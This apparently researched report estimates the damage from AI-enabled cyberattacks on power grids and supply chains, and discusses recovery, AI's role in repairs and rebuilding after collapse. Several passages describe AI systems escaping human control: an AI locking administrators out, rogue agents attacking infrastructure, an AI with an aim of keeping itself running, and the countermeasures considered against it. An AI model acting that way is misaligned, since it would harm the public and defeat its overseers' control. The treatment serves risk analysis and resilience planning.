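Some researchers suggest relying less on industrial inputs even in normal times. Moersdorf and colleagues see benefits in organic and small-scale farming but note that organic farms may need more land to grow the same amount of food. A critic quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* rejects organic farming as the solution and would rather give farmers economic reasons to adapt. Giving up high yields everywhere to prepare for a rare disaster would cost far more than keeping hand tools,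 people who know how to use them, and seed that grows well without fertiliser.

### When food exists but does not arrive

These calculations could be irrelevant if distribution and public order fail first. Cities hold only enough food for a few days or weeks, and hungry people will not stay calm until the next harvest. Farmers may refuse to sell for money that buys nothing, as German firms did before 1948. Governments may ban food exports for fear that others will, so importing countries can starve even when the world has enough food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that, even without panic, most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports after a global loss of infrastructure.

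The amount of food that has to be moved is small. A person can get 2,100 calories a day from about 620 grams of grain, so a city of a million people needs 620 tonnes a day, or 31 lorry loads of 20 tonnes. If the grain is 300 kilometres away and a lorry burns a litre of diesel every three kilometres, driving there and back uses about 6,200 litres a day in total. A government that had kept some fuel, drivers and grain could manage this, but it would also need safe roads, working water pumps and officials whom people trusted to share the food fairly.

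*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that links the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. It finds that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt the food supply, but that sharing food equally might prevent famine. If nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere damaged the grid so badly that recovery took a year, famine could be widespread. The model was checked against Venezuela's much shorter blackouts of 2019, so its forecast for a year-long outage is far less certain.

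Political conditions may therefore matter as much as harvests. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents, lists effective government, low inequality and the ability to grow one's own food among the features that help societies withstand global catastrophes. Much of this literature is theoretical, and the review included features mentioned only once. But the contrast between Cuba and North Korea also suggests that politics matters, as does the case of occupied Germany, where imported and rationed food prevented mass starvation. A country that suffers a long blackout while its neighbours still have food can probably avoid famine if its government keeps working. If every country loses its industry at once, even good governments would have to change what people eat within months and how they farm within about a year.

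## The damage AI-enabled attacks could do

A modern country would have to go months without power, fuel or transport before it starved, and no cyberattack up to December 2026 came close to causing that. A few attacks stopped physical equipment for hours or days. In the clearest cases where AI did most of the work, the attackers stole data and did not interfere with machinery.

### The record to December 2026

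On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, concluded that the attackers' only aim was destruction. The grid operator lost remote control of the wind and solar farms, but they kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to destroy data. The security firm Dragos found that the attackers had disabled some equipment beyond repair, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*.

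Seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also hit a smaller heating plant that serves 50,000 people. They stopped its steam turbine, but the operators reacted quickly, the outage was short and the heat stayed on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it.

AI seems to have played only a small part in the attacks in Poland. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a language model is suspected of helping to write the data-destroying program used against the manufacturing company, but mentions no such suspicion about the program used at the energy sites.

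In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The government has confirmed the incident but has not said which plant it was, how the attackers got in or who they were. Press reports blamed hackers linked to Iran, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). A government source called the site "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity. The plant was too small for its operator to be legally required to report cyberattacks, so the public record probably misses other incidents of this size. The published accounts contain no evidence that AI was involved.

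The same month, hackers attacked more than 100 American water facilities, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The disruption was limited, though some attacks caused flooding or a loss of pressure, and some towns told people to boil their water. In August, federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated code against a type of controller involved in most or all of these attacks, so AI probably helped with at least some of them. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* think AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed.

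AI's role is much better established in the attacks described in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice published on 5 December. (The FBI now writes "super intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order requires.) Since at least October, attackers have run largely automated campaigns against organisations in several infrastructure sectors around the world. The notice describes break-ins and stolen data, but no damage to equipment. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them against infrastructure operators.

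In late September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen cyberattacks rise as fast as the discovery of software flaws. By 24 November it was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. But the agency also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new abilities.

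The best models can do more than these incidents suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

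### A $100 billion attack on the American grid

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, has analysed how AI could contribute to an attack on the American power grid that does $100 billion of damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that this would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

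That claim is easy to check. A hundred million people without power for seven days adds up to 700 million person-days. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off over 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts. If everyone's power was out for six hours, the total was

200,000 × 6/24 = 50,000 person-days

and the American scenario would be 14,000 times as large. With three hours, it would be 28,000 times as large. If the Ukrainian figure counts household accounts of about 2.5 people each, the ratio falls to between 5,600 and 11,200. GovAI's "four orders of magnitude" is about right in each case.

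The record may have changed since 2015, though. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions reports that the American military used a cyberattack to cut power in Venezuela in January 2026, during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. If that blackout affected, say, three million people for six hours, it came to 750,000 person-days, and the $100 billion scenario would be only about 900 times as large.

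The $100 billion figure also looks reasonable. Spread over 700 million person-days, it comes to about $143 per person per day. The United States produces roughly $240 per person per day, so GovAI's scenario implies that the blacked-out region loses a little over half its output for a week.

For the country as a whole, this would be a serious, recession-sized shock for a week but a small one over a year. $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of annual American output, which is around $30 trillion. An average war costs the country where it is fought roughly 30 times that share. If the grid's equipment survived, most factories could restart within days of power returning, and recovery would take weeks.

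### Coordination as the limit

GovAI considers two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage important equipment, or trigger a blackout and then stop operators from ending it. GovAI finds no single technical step hard enough to rule out either. The hard part would be combining many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

A large attack is also easier to discover before it starts. Suppose the attackers need 30 days to prepare and each site has a 0.1 percent chance per day of noticing them. With one site, the chance that someone notices is 3 percent. With 100 sites, it's 95 percent (1 − 0.999^3000), and one discovery could alert the other sites if the defenders share the warning.

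AI could weaken this limit. If it cut preparation to three days, the chance of at least one of the 100 sites noticing would fall to 26 percent. Computing costs would be small. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 per successful run, so attacking a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000. Real networks have defenders, and damaging physical equipment takes more than breaking into a company's computers. But people struggle to manage a hundred operations at once mainly because skilled people are scarce, and AI agents can be copied.

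GovAI still doubts that the $100 billion scenario should trigger its own costly precautions. Leading states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so AI might change little for them. An AI system that enabled unskilled people to do it would probably be even more dangerous in other fields. GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier and may be a more useful warning level.

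### Smaller and larger scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models several kinds of attack, including sabotage of a small and a large infrastructure operator. In the scenario with the large operator, one of the world's most capable hacking organisations attacks an American electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers. About one million customers lose power, and demand on the grid falls by 3 to 5 gigawatts.

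At 2.5 people per customer, one million customers is 2.5 million people. At GovAI's figure of $143 per person per day, a week without power would cost about $2.5 billion. It would take four such attacks at once to reach $10 billion and forty to reach $100 billion.

A scenario that the insurance market Lloyd's of London developed with the University of Cambridge is far more expensive. In it, hackers black out 15 states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power and costing $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. That is between two and ten times GovAI's figure, which covers slightly fewer people. The cost is probably higher because the attackers damage generators, so part of the region is still waiting for repairs long after the first week.

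*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects published scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems and estimates what each would cost. In one, an AI system locks administrators out, people stop trusting AI, and organisations take their systems offline. For a severe version, the *Playbook* scales up the damage from Hurricane Maria to the whole United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87 percent of the island's yearly GDP.

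Hurricane Maria's damage to Puerto Rico would be equivalent to about $26 trillion in the United States if scaled by GDP, but about $9 trillion if scaled by population. Both figures are poor guides to the damage from a cyberattack. Much of Maria's cost was wrecked homes and power lines, and a cyberattack would leave most of them standing. But a country in which every region was down would have less outside help than Puerto Rico did.

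| Scenario | People affected | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large electricity company | About 2.5 million | One week (assumed) | About $2.5 billion (calculated) |
| GovAI's smaller attack | About 10 million (calculated) | One week (assumed) | $10 billion |
| GovAI's main scenario | About 100 million | About a week | $100 billion |
| Lloyd's | 93 million | Probably weeks for some | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |
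| Maria's damage across the whole country | About 340 million | Months | $9–26 trillion (calculated) |

The costs rise faster than the number of people affected, because the larger scenarios also last longer. Repair time therefore matters at least as much as the number of places hit.

### When only the computers are lost

In June 2017 a data-destroying program that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Meanwhile the company moved about 80 percent of its usual cargo, largely through manual processes. Some staff spent nearly two more months restoring the rest of the software, and the attack cost Maersk up to $300 million. The company recovered quickly partly by luck, because the only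 surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack.

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, took longer to recover. It shut down its own systems to contain an attack at the end of August 2025 and made no cars for more than a month. It restarted in stages from 8 October and was back to normal production by mid-November, about eleven weeks after the attack. The Next Web puts the cost to the British economy at $2.5 billion. Many of Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers had no other large customer and ran short of cash, so the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support them. This was disorganisation, as in the Soviet collapse, but far easier to fix because everyone expected Jaguar Land Rover to be back within weeks.

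Both companies had outside specialists to call on. As many as 600 people worked on Maersk's recovery, or about 6,000 person-days over the ten days. If an attack disabled 100 companies of that size at once, they would need 600,000 person-days. A country with 20,000 suitable specialists could do the work in 30 days, but one with 5,000 would take 120 days. In practice the specialists would start with power companies, fuel suppliers and banks, so ordinary factories would wait longest.

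In the United States, the job of setting those priorities would fall mainly to CISA, which lacks clear authority to direct other parts of government in a crisis, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. The attack would probably also have disrupted the communications that officials would need to agree on priorities.

### When machines break

Cyberattacks can also destroy machinery. The best-known case is the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2009, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites as an example of what states could do without AI. It ruined about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran could make its own and replaced most of them within months. The Polish attackers broke smaller devices, which cost far less than a turbine and are sold in quantity.

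As in Ukraine, repair time depends mostly on which equipment is damaged. A cyberattack is unlikely to destroy a whole power station, as a missile can, but if it ruined a few large transformers, the country could wait years for replacements.

It's hard to say how many large machines an attack could break. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack that destroys dozens at once, and mechanical safety devices would save many. But an attack wouldn't have to break very many to be serious, because spares and diverted orders could replace only a few lost transformers.

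### When the attackers come back

Repairs take much longer if the attackers can return and undo them, as Russia has done to Ukraine's power plants. Similarly, a company that rebuilds its network without knowing how the attackers got in may leave the same route open. The Polish investigators took more than three months to find out how attackers had entered a single plant.

Suppose a company needs n days of undisturbed work to rebuild, and there is a chance q each day that the attackers get back in and ruin everything done so far. The average time to finish is then

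days = [(1 − q)^(−n) − 1] / q

With ten days of work, as at Maersk, the time grows very quickly as q rises. The last column shows the average time if the company instead rebuilds in ten separate one-day parts and can protect each part once it is finished. That average is 10 / (1 − q) days.

| Chance per day that attackers undo the work | Days to rebuild everything at once | Days to rebuild in ten protected parts |
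|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 19 | 11 |
| 20% | 42 | 13 |
| 30% | 115 | 14 |
| 50% | about 2,000 | 20 |

The model is crude, since a determined attacker would rarely ruin everything and defenders learn from each attempt. But it shows why isolation matters. At a 30 percent daily risk, a company that can keep finished parts safe recovers eight times as fast as one that can't.

Human attackers need sleep and lose interest, and a missile can be used only once, but an automated attacker can test a rebuilt network around the clock for as long as someone pays for the computing. Once defenders install a fix for a flaw, however, the attacker needs a new flaw to attack the updated systems. Whether q stays high depends on whether AI finds new flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

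### Can defenders keep up?

Axios' *The Big One* (2026), based on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, argues that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by speeding up and multiplying existing methods. The number of specialists Maersk needed for its recovery supports this, since a hundred ordinary attacks that would be a nuisance over ten years could occupy every available specialist if they came in one week.

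The variety of equipment is a partial defence, because a program designed to damage one plant may do nothing at the next. Dragos made a similar point about Poland, where attackers would have needed detailed knowledge of how each system was set up to take control of the equipment. The American grid has more than 7,300 power plants and thousands of separate electricity companies, though CSIS counts this as a weakness because some of the companies have little money for security.

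A human team that needed two months to study each plant would take nearly 17 years to study a hundred. This is the kind of work AI speeds up most. A specialist quoted by Axios said that hackers used to have to obtain a device or study its manuals before attacking it. Plants with different owners also have more similar systems than one might expect. CERT Polska found that a mistake that helped the attackers at the smaller heating plant was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread in other countries.

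Defenders have AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. According to S&P Global, a presidential order in June 2026 set up a channel for American infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to work together on repairs.

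Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can let an AI agent try things without worrying about breaking something, whereas a power company has to be sure that an automated change won't cause an outage.

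Fixes also reach infrastructure slowly. A phone can install an update overnight, but an operator may have to stop a pump or turbine to update its controller, and so may wait until the next planned maintenance. If AI finds flaws in everything at once, many power stations could remain vulnerable for months or years after phones and office computers are well protected. The FBI's advice partly addresses the difference in speed by recommending that organisations let software cut off compromised accounts automatically and have people review the decision afterwards.

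### States, criminals and uncontrolled AI

Several states are capable of serious attacks, and China, Russia and Iran account for 39 of the 62 cyberattacks on the energy sector that CSIS counts as attributed. In peacetime, these states hold back mostly for fear of retaliation. The risk models for a large electricity company assume an attacker who wants to do billions of dollars of damage, but not enough to make retaliation certain. By this reasoning, a state would probably avoid a $100 billion attack unless it was already at war or expected to be soon.

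Deterrence is weaker when nobody knows whom to blame. CERT Polska blamed one Russian group for the December attacks, private researchers blamed another, and Britain has not officially blamed anyone for the July shutdown. In a war, deterrence may fail altogether. Iran's attacks on Western countries increased after American and Israeli air strikes began in February 2026, and the reported attack on Venezuela's power supply accompanied a military raid. A state at war could also bomb the power stations it hacks, so repair crews might have to deal with both kinds of attack at once. Of the plausible cases, this is the closest to Ukraine's experience and would probably take the longest to recover from.

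Criminals usually want money, so they have a reason to leave their victims able to pay and recover. They can still do far more damage than they intend. In 2021 a criminal attack on the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led the company to shut its pipeline for five days, interrupting about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel supply. The company paid a ransom of about $4.5 million, but the wider cost was hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

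*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that terrorists may want lasting damage and have less to fear from retaliation than states do. Most have so far lacked the skills, so AI could change their abilities more than any state's, and safeguards on AI models matter most for this group. Those safeguards have limits, since the NCSC has found that attackers are using cheap open models. Small groups would still find it difficult to damage equipment at many sites, so they seem more likely to cause many local outages than a national one.

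An AI system acting outside human control would have no country that victims could retaliate against and no ransom to collect. It could also run many copies of itself, which would weaken the coordination limit that GovAI found. There is little evidence of such attacks on infrastructure. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems in the summer of 2026, but this was an unintended side effect of security tests that asked the models to hack.

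An AI system that aimed to keep running would have reason to spare the grid, or at least the parts that supply it, because the data centres it runs in need electricity, cooling water and replacement chips. A system without that aim would lack this reason, and even a system that had it could cause a blackout by mistake while pursuing something else. People could try to stop the system by switching off the computers it runs on, though they might need some of the same computers for the repairs.

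## How AI could help or hinder rebuilding

The AI abilities that help attackers study an unfamiliar power plant could also help engineers repair one. AI could explain old manuals to new staff, redesign a product around a missing part, rewrite the software that controls a machine, or work out the best order for repairs. But the leading models run in data centres that need electricity and networks, and people who rely on automation may forget how to work without it.

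### Novices with an AI helper

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind. In it, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest could use the internet with AI blocked. Nobody taught either group the tasks.

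Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the intermediate results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.7 to 2.6.

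The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what careful handling or a healthy cell looks like. Today's models are much better, so the trial probably understates what they could do. But a beginner still has to notice what went wrong and describe it, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

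A system that watches the work can avoid some of these problems. *TanCRAFT* (2026) tested one that warns people before they make a likely mistake in an assembly task. People who got these warnings made 0.9 mistakes on average, compared with 4.9 without help and 2.0 when the system responded only after a mistake. The success rate rose from 45 to 70 percent. Warning people as they work is closer to how a craftsman teaches an apprentice, but the tasks took only two or three minutes.

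Other trials are just as unlike rebuilding a turbine. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), a robot talked people through connecting ten numbered wires to light a lamp. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) had eight participants, and *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had twelve. In both studies, each person tried every kind of guidance, so practice with one could improve their results with the next.

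People who do a task with AI's help may not learn to do it better on their own. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI that points out possible growths. The less experienced doctors found growths in 32 percent of patients before they had the AI and in 40 percent while using it. Once the AI was gone, their rate was no higher than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

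AI can get a beginner through some steps that used to need a teacher, but there is little evidence that it passes on tacit knowledge. It also can't explain what nobody recorded, like the impurity in Fogbank. It should be more useful to people with related skills, who can spot a bad answer. The workshops that made Toyota's brake valves in 1997, for example, already knew how to run their machines but needed to understand an unfamiliar drawing.

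### Redesigning parts and software

When a part is missing, engineers can often design around it, and AI could make this faster. In the earlier example of firms that lose most of one input, output was back to 82 percent of normal after a year of adjusting. If AI shortened that year to three months, the firms would reach the same output nine months sooner. Nine months is an upper limit, because part of the year goes to testing the new design and making tools for it.

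Control software has the same limit. Suppose a pump's usual chip is unavailable, and moving its program to another chip takes 8 weeks of writing code and 12 weeks of tests on the real machine. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the job shrinks from 20 weeks to 12.8. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, testing would still take 12 weeks. Engineers could skip some of the tests, but a wrong setting can wreck the equipment.

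Using AI to solve problems faster may save little time when other things cause most of the delay. In the Fogbank programme, fixing the fault took only about one of the eight years, so halving that time with AI would have saved about six months. AI could save a larger share of the time after a cyberattack that leaves the machines intact, because much of the work is then reading logs and rebuilding software. The investigators in Poland spent months on this kind of work.

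### Which repairs to do first

Suppose one crew has three damaged sites. The largest would restore 300 MW after 12 days of work, the second 200 MW after two days, and the smallest 100 MW after one day. The crew needs 15 days whatever the order, but customers lose very different amounts of power:

| Order of repair | Power lost while waiting |
|---|---|
| 300 MW site, then 200, then 100 | 12 × 300 + 14 × 200 + 15 × 100 = 7,900 megawatt-days |
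| 200 MW site, then 100, then 300 | 2 × 200 + 3 × 100 + 15 × 300 = 5,200 megawatt-days |

Starting repairs with the sites that restore the most power per day of work cuts the loss by a third. A clerk with a calculator can work out that order without AI. Ordinary planning software can handle harder cases, where crews share spare parts and some sites can't restart before others. AI is more likely to help by turning photographs, phone calls and incomplete damage reports into the list of sites that the planner needs.

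Factories already use AI for maintenance, with unclear results. Turlica (2026), in *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor*, reports that 58 percent of maintenance teams use it and 75 percent see measurable value within six months. Yet 79 percent of teams had at least as much unplanned downtime as the year before. The figures don't separate teams that use AI from those that don't, so downtime might have been higher without it. Still, they suggest that a lack of good advice isn't these teams' main problem.

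### A model that runs on one computer

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, keeps working when the internet fails. According to IntuitionLabs, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can read pictures as well as text. The full version takes up 55 gigabytes (GB). The download page *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* lists a 17.8 GB version, which stores each parameter less precisely, in about five bits instead of sixteen, and fits on a cheap memory stick. This version needs 17 to 19 GB of memory to run, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B*, and the hardware seller ZimaSpace recommends a computer with 32 GB to leave room for everything else.

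To produce each token, which is about three quarters of a word, the computer has to read the whole file from memory. So the top speed is

tokens per second = memory speed / file size

Ordinary computer memory delivers roughly 90 GB per second, which gives 5 tokens per second. A powerful graphics card delivers about 1,000 GB per second, which gives at most 56 tokens per second and perhaps 50 in practice.

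The table assumes answers of 3,000 tokens, including the model's working. It also assumes that a small generator produces 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per litre of diesel, and that a 400-watt solar panel produces 1.6 kWh on a sunny day and 0.3 kWh on a dull winter day.

| | Ordinary computer | Computer with a powerful graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Power while answering | 100 watts | 500 watts |
| Time per answer | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
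| Energy per answer | 17 watt-hours | 8 watt-hours |
| Answers per litre of diesel | 180 | 360 |
| Answers per panel, sunny day | 96 | 192 |
| Answers per panel, dull winter day | 18 | 36 |

The computer that draws more power uses less energy per answer because it finishes much sooner. *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from the Hazy Research group at Stanford University, instead divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws. The slower computer would score five times higher on that measure, which is the right one to use if the power supply is tiny but not if fuel is scarce. Either computer would need little fuel. Running day and night, the faster one could answer about 1,440 questions a day on four litres of diesel.

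Bigger models need more memory than a repair depot would have. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 2.74 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B. At the same compression it would need about 1,800 GB of memory, as much as fourteen top-end laptops have together. Smaller models are improving quickly, though. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the top score on a widely used index among models that fit on a 128 GB laptop rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. According to Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), such models can now answer most of what people ask their personal AI assistants. At this rate of improvement, an emergency copy is worth replacing every year.

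A downloaded model is trained on public text, which won't show how a particular substation is wired, so operators would have to store their own manuals and drawings with it. Qwen3.8-27B can process about 190,000 words at once, enough for a long manual, if the computer has enough memory. Someone also has to download the model and practise using it before the disaster.

### When the best models are out of reach

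The leading commercial AI models run in data centres, and people cannot keep copies on a memory stick. Some of these data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. During a power shortage, running a 500 MW data centre would take as much electricity as supplying half a million homes with a kilowatt each. Backup generators usually have only enough fuel for days, and the chips in data centres are among the hardest products in the world to replace.

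A blackout in one country need not cut off access to AI, because the data centre can be on another continent and a repair crew needs only a satellite link and a charged laptop to reach it. The leading models are then a form of outside help that is easy to send. They would be unavailable in disasters that also cut off other outside help, such as damage to many countries at once or a collapse of the networks between them. Companies that had come to depend on the models in normal times would then lose their help with planning repairs and their usual way of working on the same day. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

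### Forgetting how to run the plant

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice people get for the moment when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI.

The closest evidence for heavy industry comes from a student experiment. James Henry of Lamar University spent three weeks teaching engineering students to run a simulated column that separates butane from other fuels, and some of them then let automatic control run it. After one week their skill had dropped by about 10 percent. After two weeks their accuracy had fallen from about 60 to 30 percent, and it stayed there however long the automation ran (reported by the engineer Dave Strobhar in *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*, Chemical Processing, 2023).

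Strobhar expects real operators to do better than students but to follow the same pattern. They may well forget more slowly, since the students had only just learned. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' ability to handle the aircraft largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a fault and decide what to do next. Operators of a damaged plant would need those diagnostic and decision-making skills.

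Medical evidence on whether using AI erodes skill is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced Polish doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of unaided bowel examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards, but the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect the rate. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found growths in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doctors also kept doing the examination by hand throughout, whereas the operator of an automated plant may not run the process manually for weeks.

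Manual operation has already been useful. The July 2026 attacks on American water utilities forced many to run their equipment by hand, according to the law firm McCarter & English. But Government Technology reports that some water systems can't be run this way, and that in rural areas one person may supervise several systems remotely. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time staff (168 hours in a week divided by 40). If one person normally monitors five sites, putting someone at each site to run it by hand takes 21 staff instead of about four. A utility could therefore keep its staff trained in manual operation and still have too few people.

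Some plants switch off automatic control for a week at a time so that operators can practise. This is expensive, and if skill fades within two weeks, an occasional week of practice won't preserve it. Strobhar suggests an hour of practice per shift instead. With 12-hour shifts, that gives up about 8 percent of the financial benefit of automation. Simulators may be cheaper, and they can include the total shutdowns that nobody wants to rehearse on a real plant.

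### Switching off AI during an attack

Stopping an AI-enabled attack might mean shutting down the AI services or networks that the attackers use, and repair crews may depend on the same ones. In a 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer examined three measures that the United States could take alone against a rogue AI spread around the world: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. The nuclear explosions would damage power grids that people would then need to repair. The internet shutdown would leave power stations standing but cut off payments, orders for parts and expert advice.

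Most published estimates of the cost of internet shutdowns cover short, national ones. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country loses about $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, that is about $800 million a day, or 1 percent of daily output. The loss would surely be larger today because far more business runs online. If a tenth of output stopped, the shutdown would cost about $8 billion a day. In 12 days, it would cost about as much as the $100 billion grid attack in GovAI's scenario.

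A smaller measure is for each company to disconnect its own network while it rebuilds. In the earlier model of attackers who return, ten days of rebuilding took 19 days on average if the attackers had a 10 percent chance each day of undoing all the work. Suppose that disconnecting keeps them out but doubles the work to 20 days, because staff lose their online tools and advice. Disconnecting is faster than staying connected if the daily risk is above about 11 percent. If an AI model on a local computer keeps the work down to 15 days, disconnecting is faster above about 7 percent. Local AI models therefore make it easier to disconnect early, but they don't help if the attackers are still hiding inside the network.

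Switching off commercial AI services makes sense only if the attack runs on them. Attackers running open models on their own computers could continue, while repair crews would lose AI help. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. Governments could agree in advance who may order a shutdown, which repair organisations keep their access, and how to restore services.

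### Help that may not be there

Suppose a crew can restart a plant in 10 days without AI and in 5 days with it. After years of relying on AI, the same crew would need 20 days if it were unavailable. If p is the chance that AI works when the crew needs it, the average time is

days = 5 × p + 20 × (1 − p)

Suppose a repair crew that doesn't rely on AI needs 10 days to finish a job, while a crew that does rely on it needs 5 days when the AI works and 20 when it doesn't. AI then saves time on average only if it works in more than two thirds of emergencies. With regular practice by hand, the crew that relies on AI might need 15 days without it instead of 20, and AI would save time on average if it worked in more than half of emergencies. If a stored model let that crew finish in 8 days without a network, it would be faster than the crew without AI in every case.

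These numbers are invented, but p certainly varies with the disaster. It is close to 1 when an attack hits one company or region, so AI should shorten recovery there, especially from damage to software and records. It is lowest in a long blackout across many countries. A crew that benefits from AI on average could still be slower in the worst disasters than if it had never used AI, unless it had kept its manual skills or its own working AI model.

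## Rebuilding industry after a global collapse

West Germany, Japan, Russia and Ukraine all had neighbours or allies whose industry still worked. After a global collapse, no country would have that help. In the worst cases, most people would also be dead. If 90 percent died, about 800 million would remain.

No society has had to rebuild industry after a global collapse, so researchers estimate the recovery time from how long people took to industrialise the first time. Their estimates range from about a century to 33,000 years.

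### Why post-war growth rates don't apply

Japan's industry grew so fast after 1946 largely because it could restart idle plants with its surviving workers and with materials from abroad. After a global collapse, survivors could also restart some idle plants, as long as spare parts lasted and enough people knew how to run them. Beyond that, they would have to make their own machines.

The table uses the recovery-time formula to show how long an economy left with 5 percent of its output would take to regain its old level if growth were slower.

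| Growth per year | Years to the old level |
|---|---|
| 15% | 21 |
| 2% | 151 |
| 0.6% | about 500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Before industry, growth of even a few tenths of a percent a year was fast.

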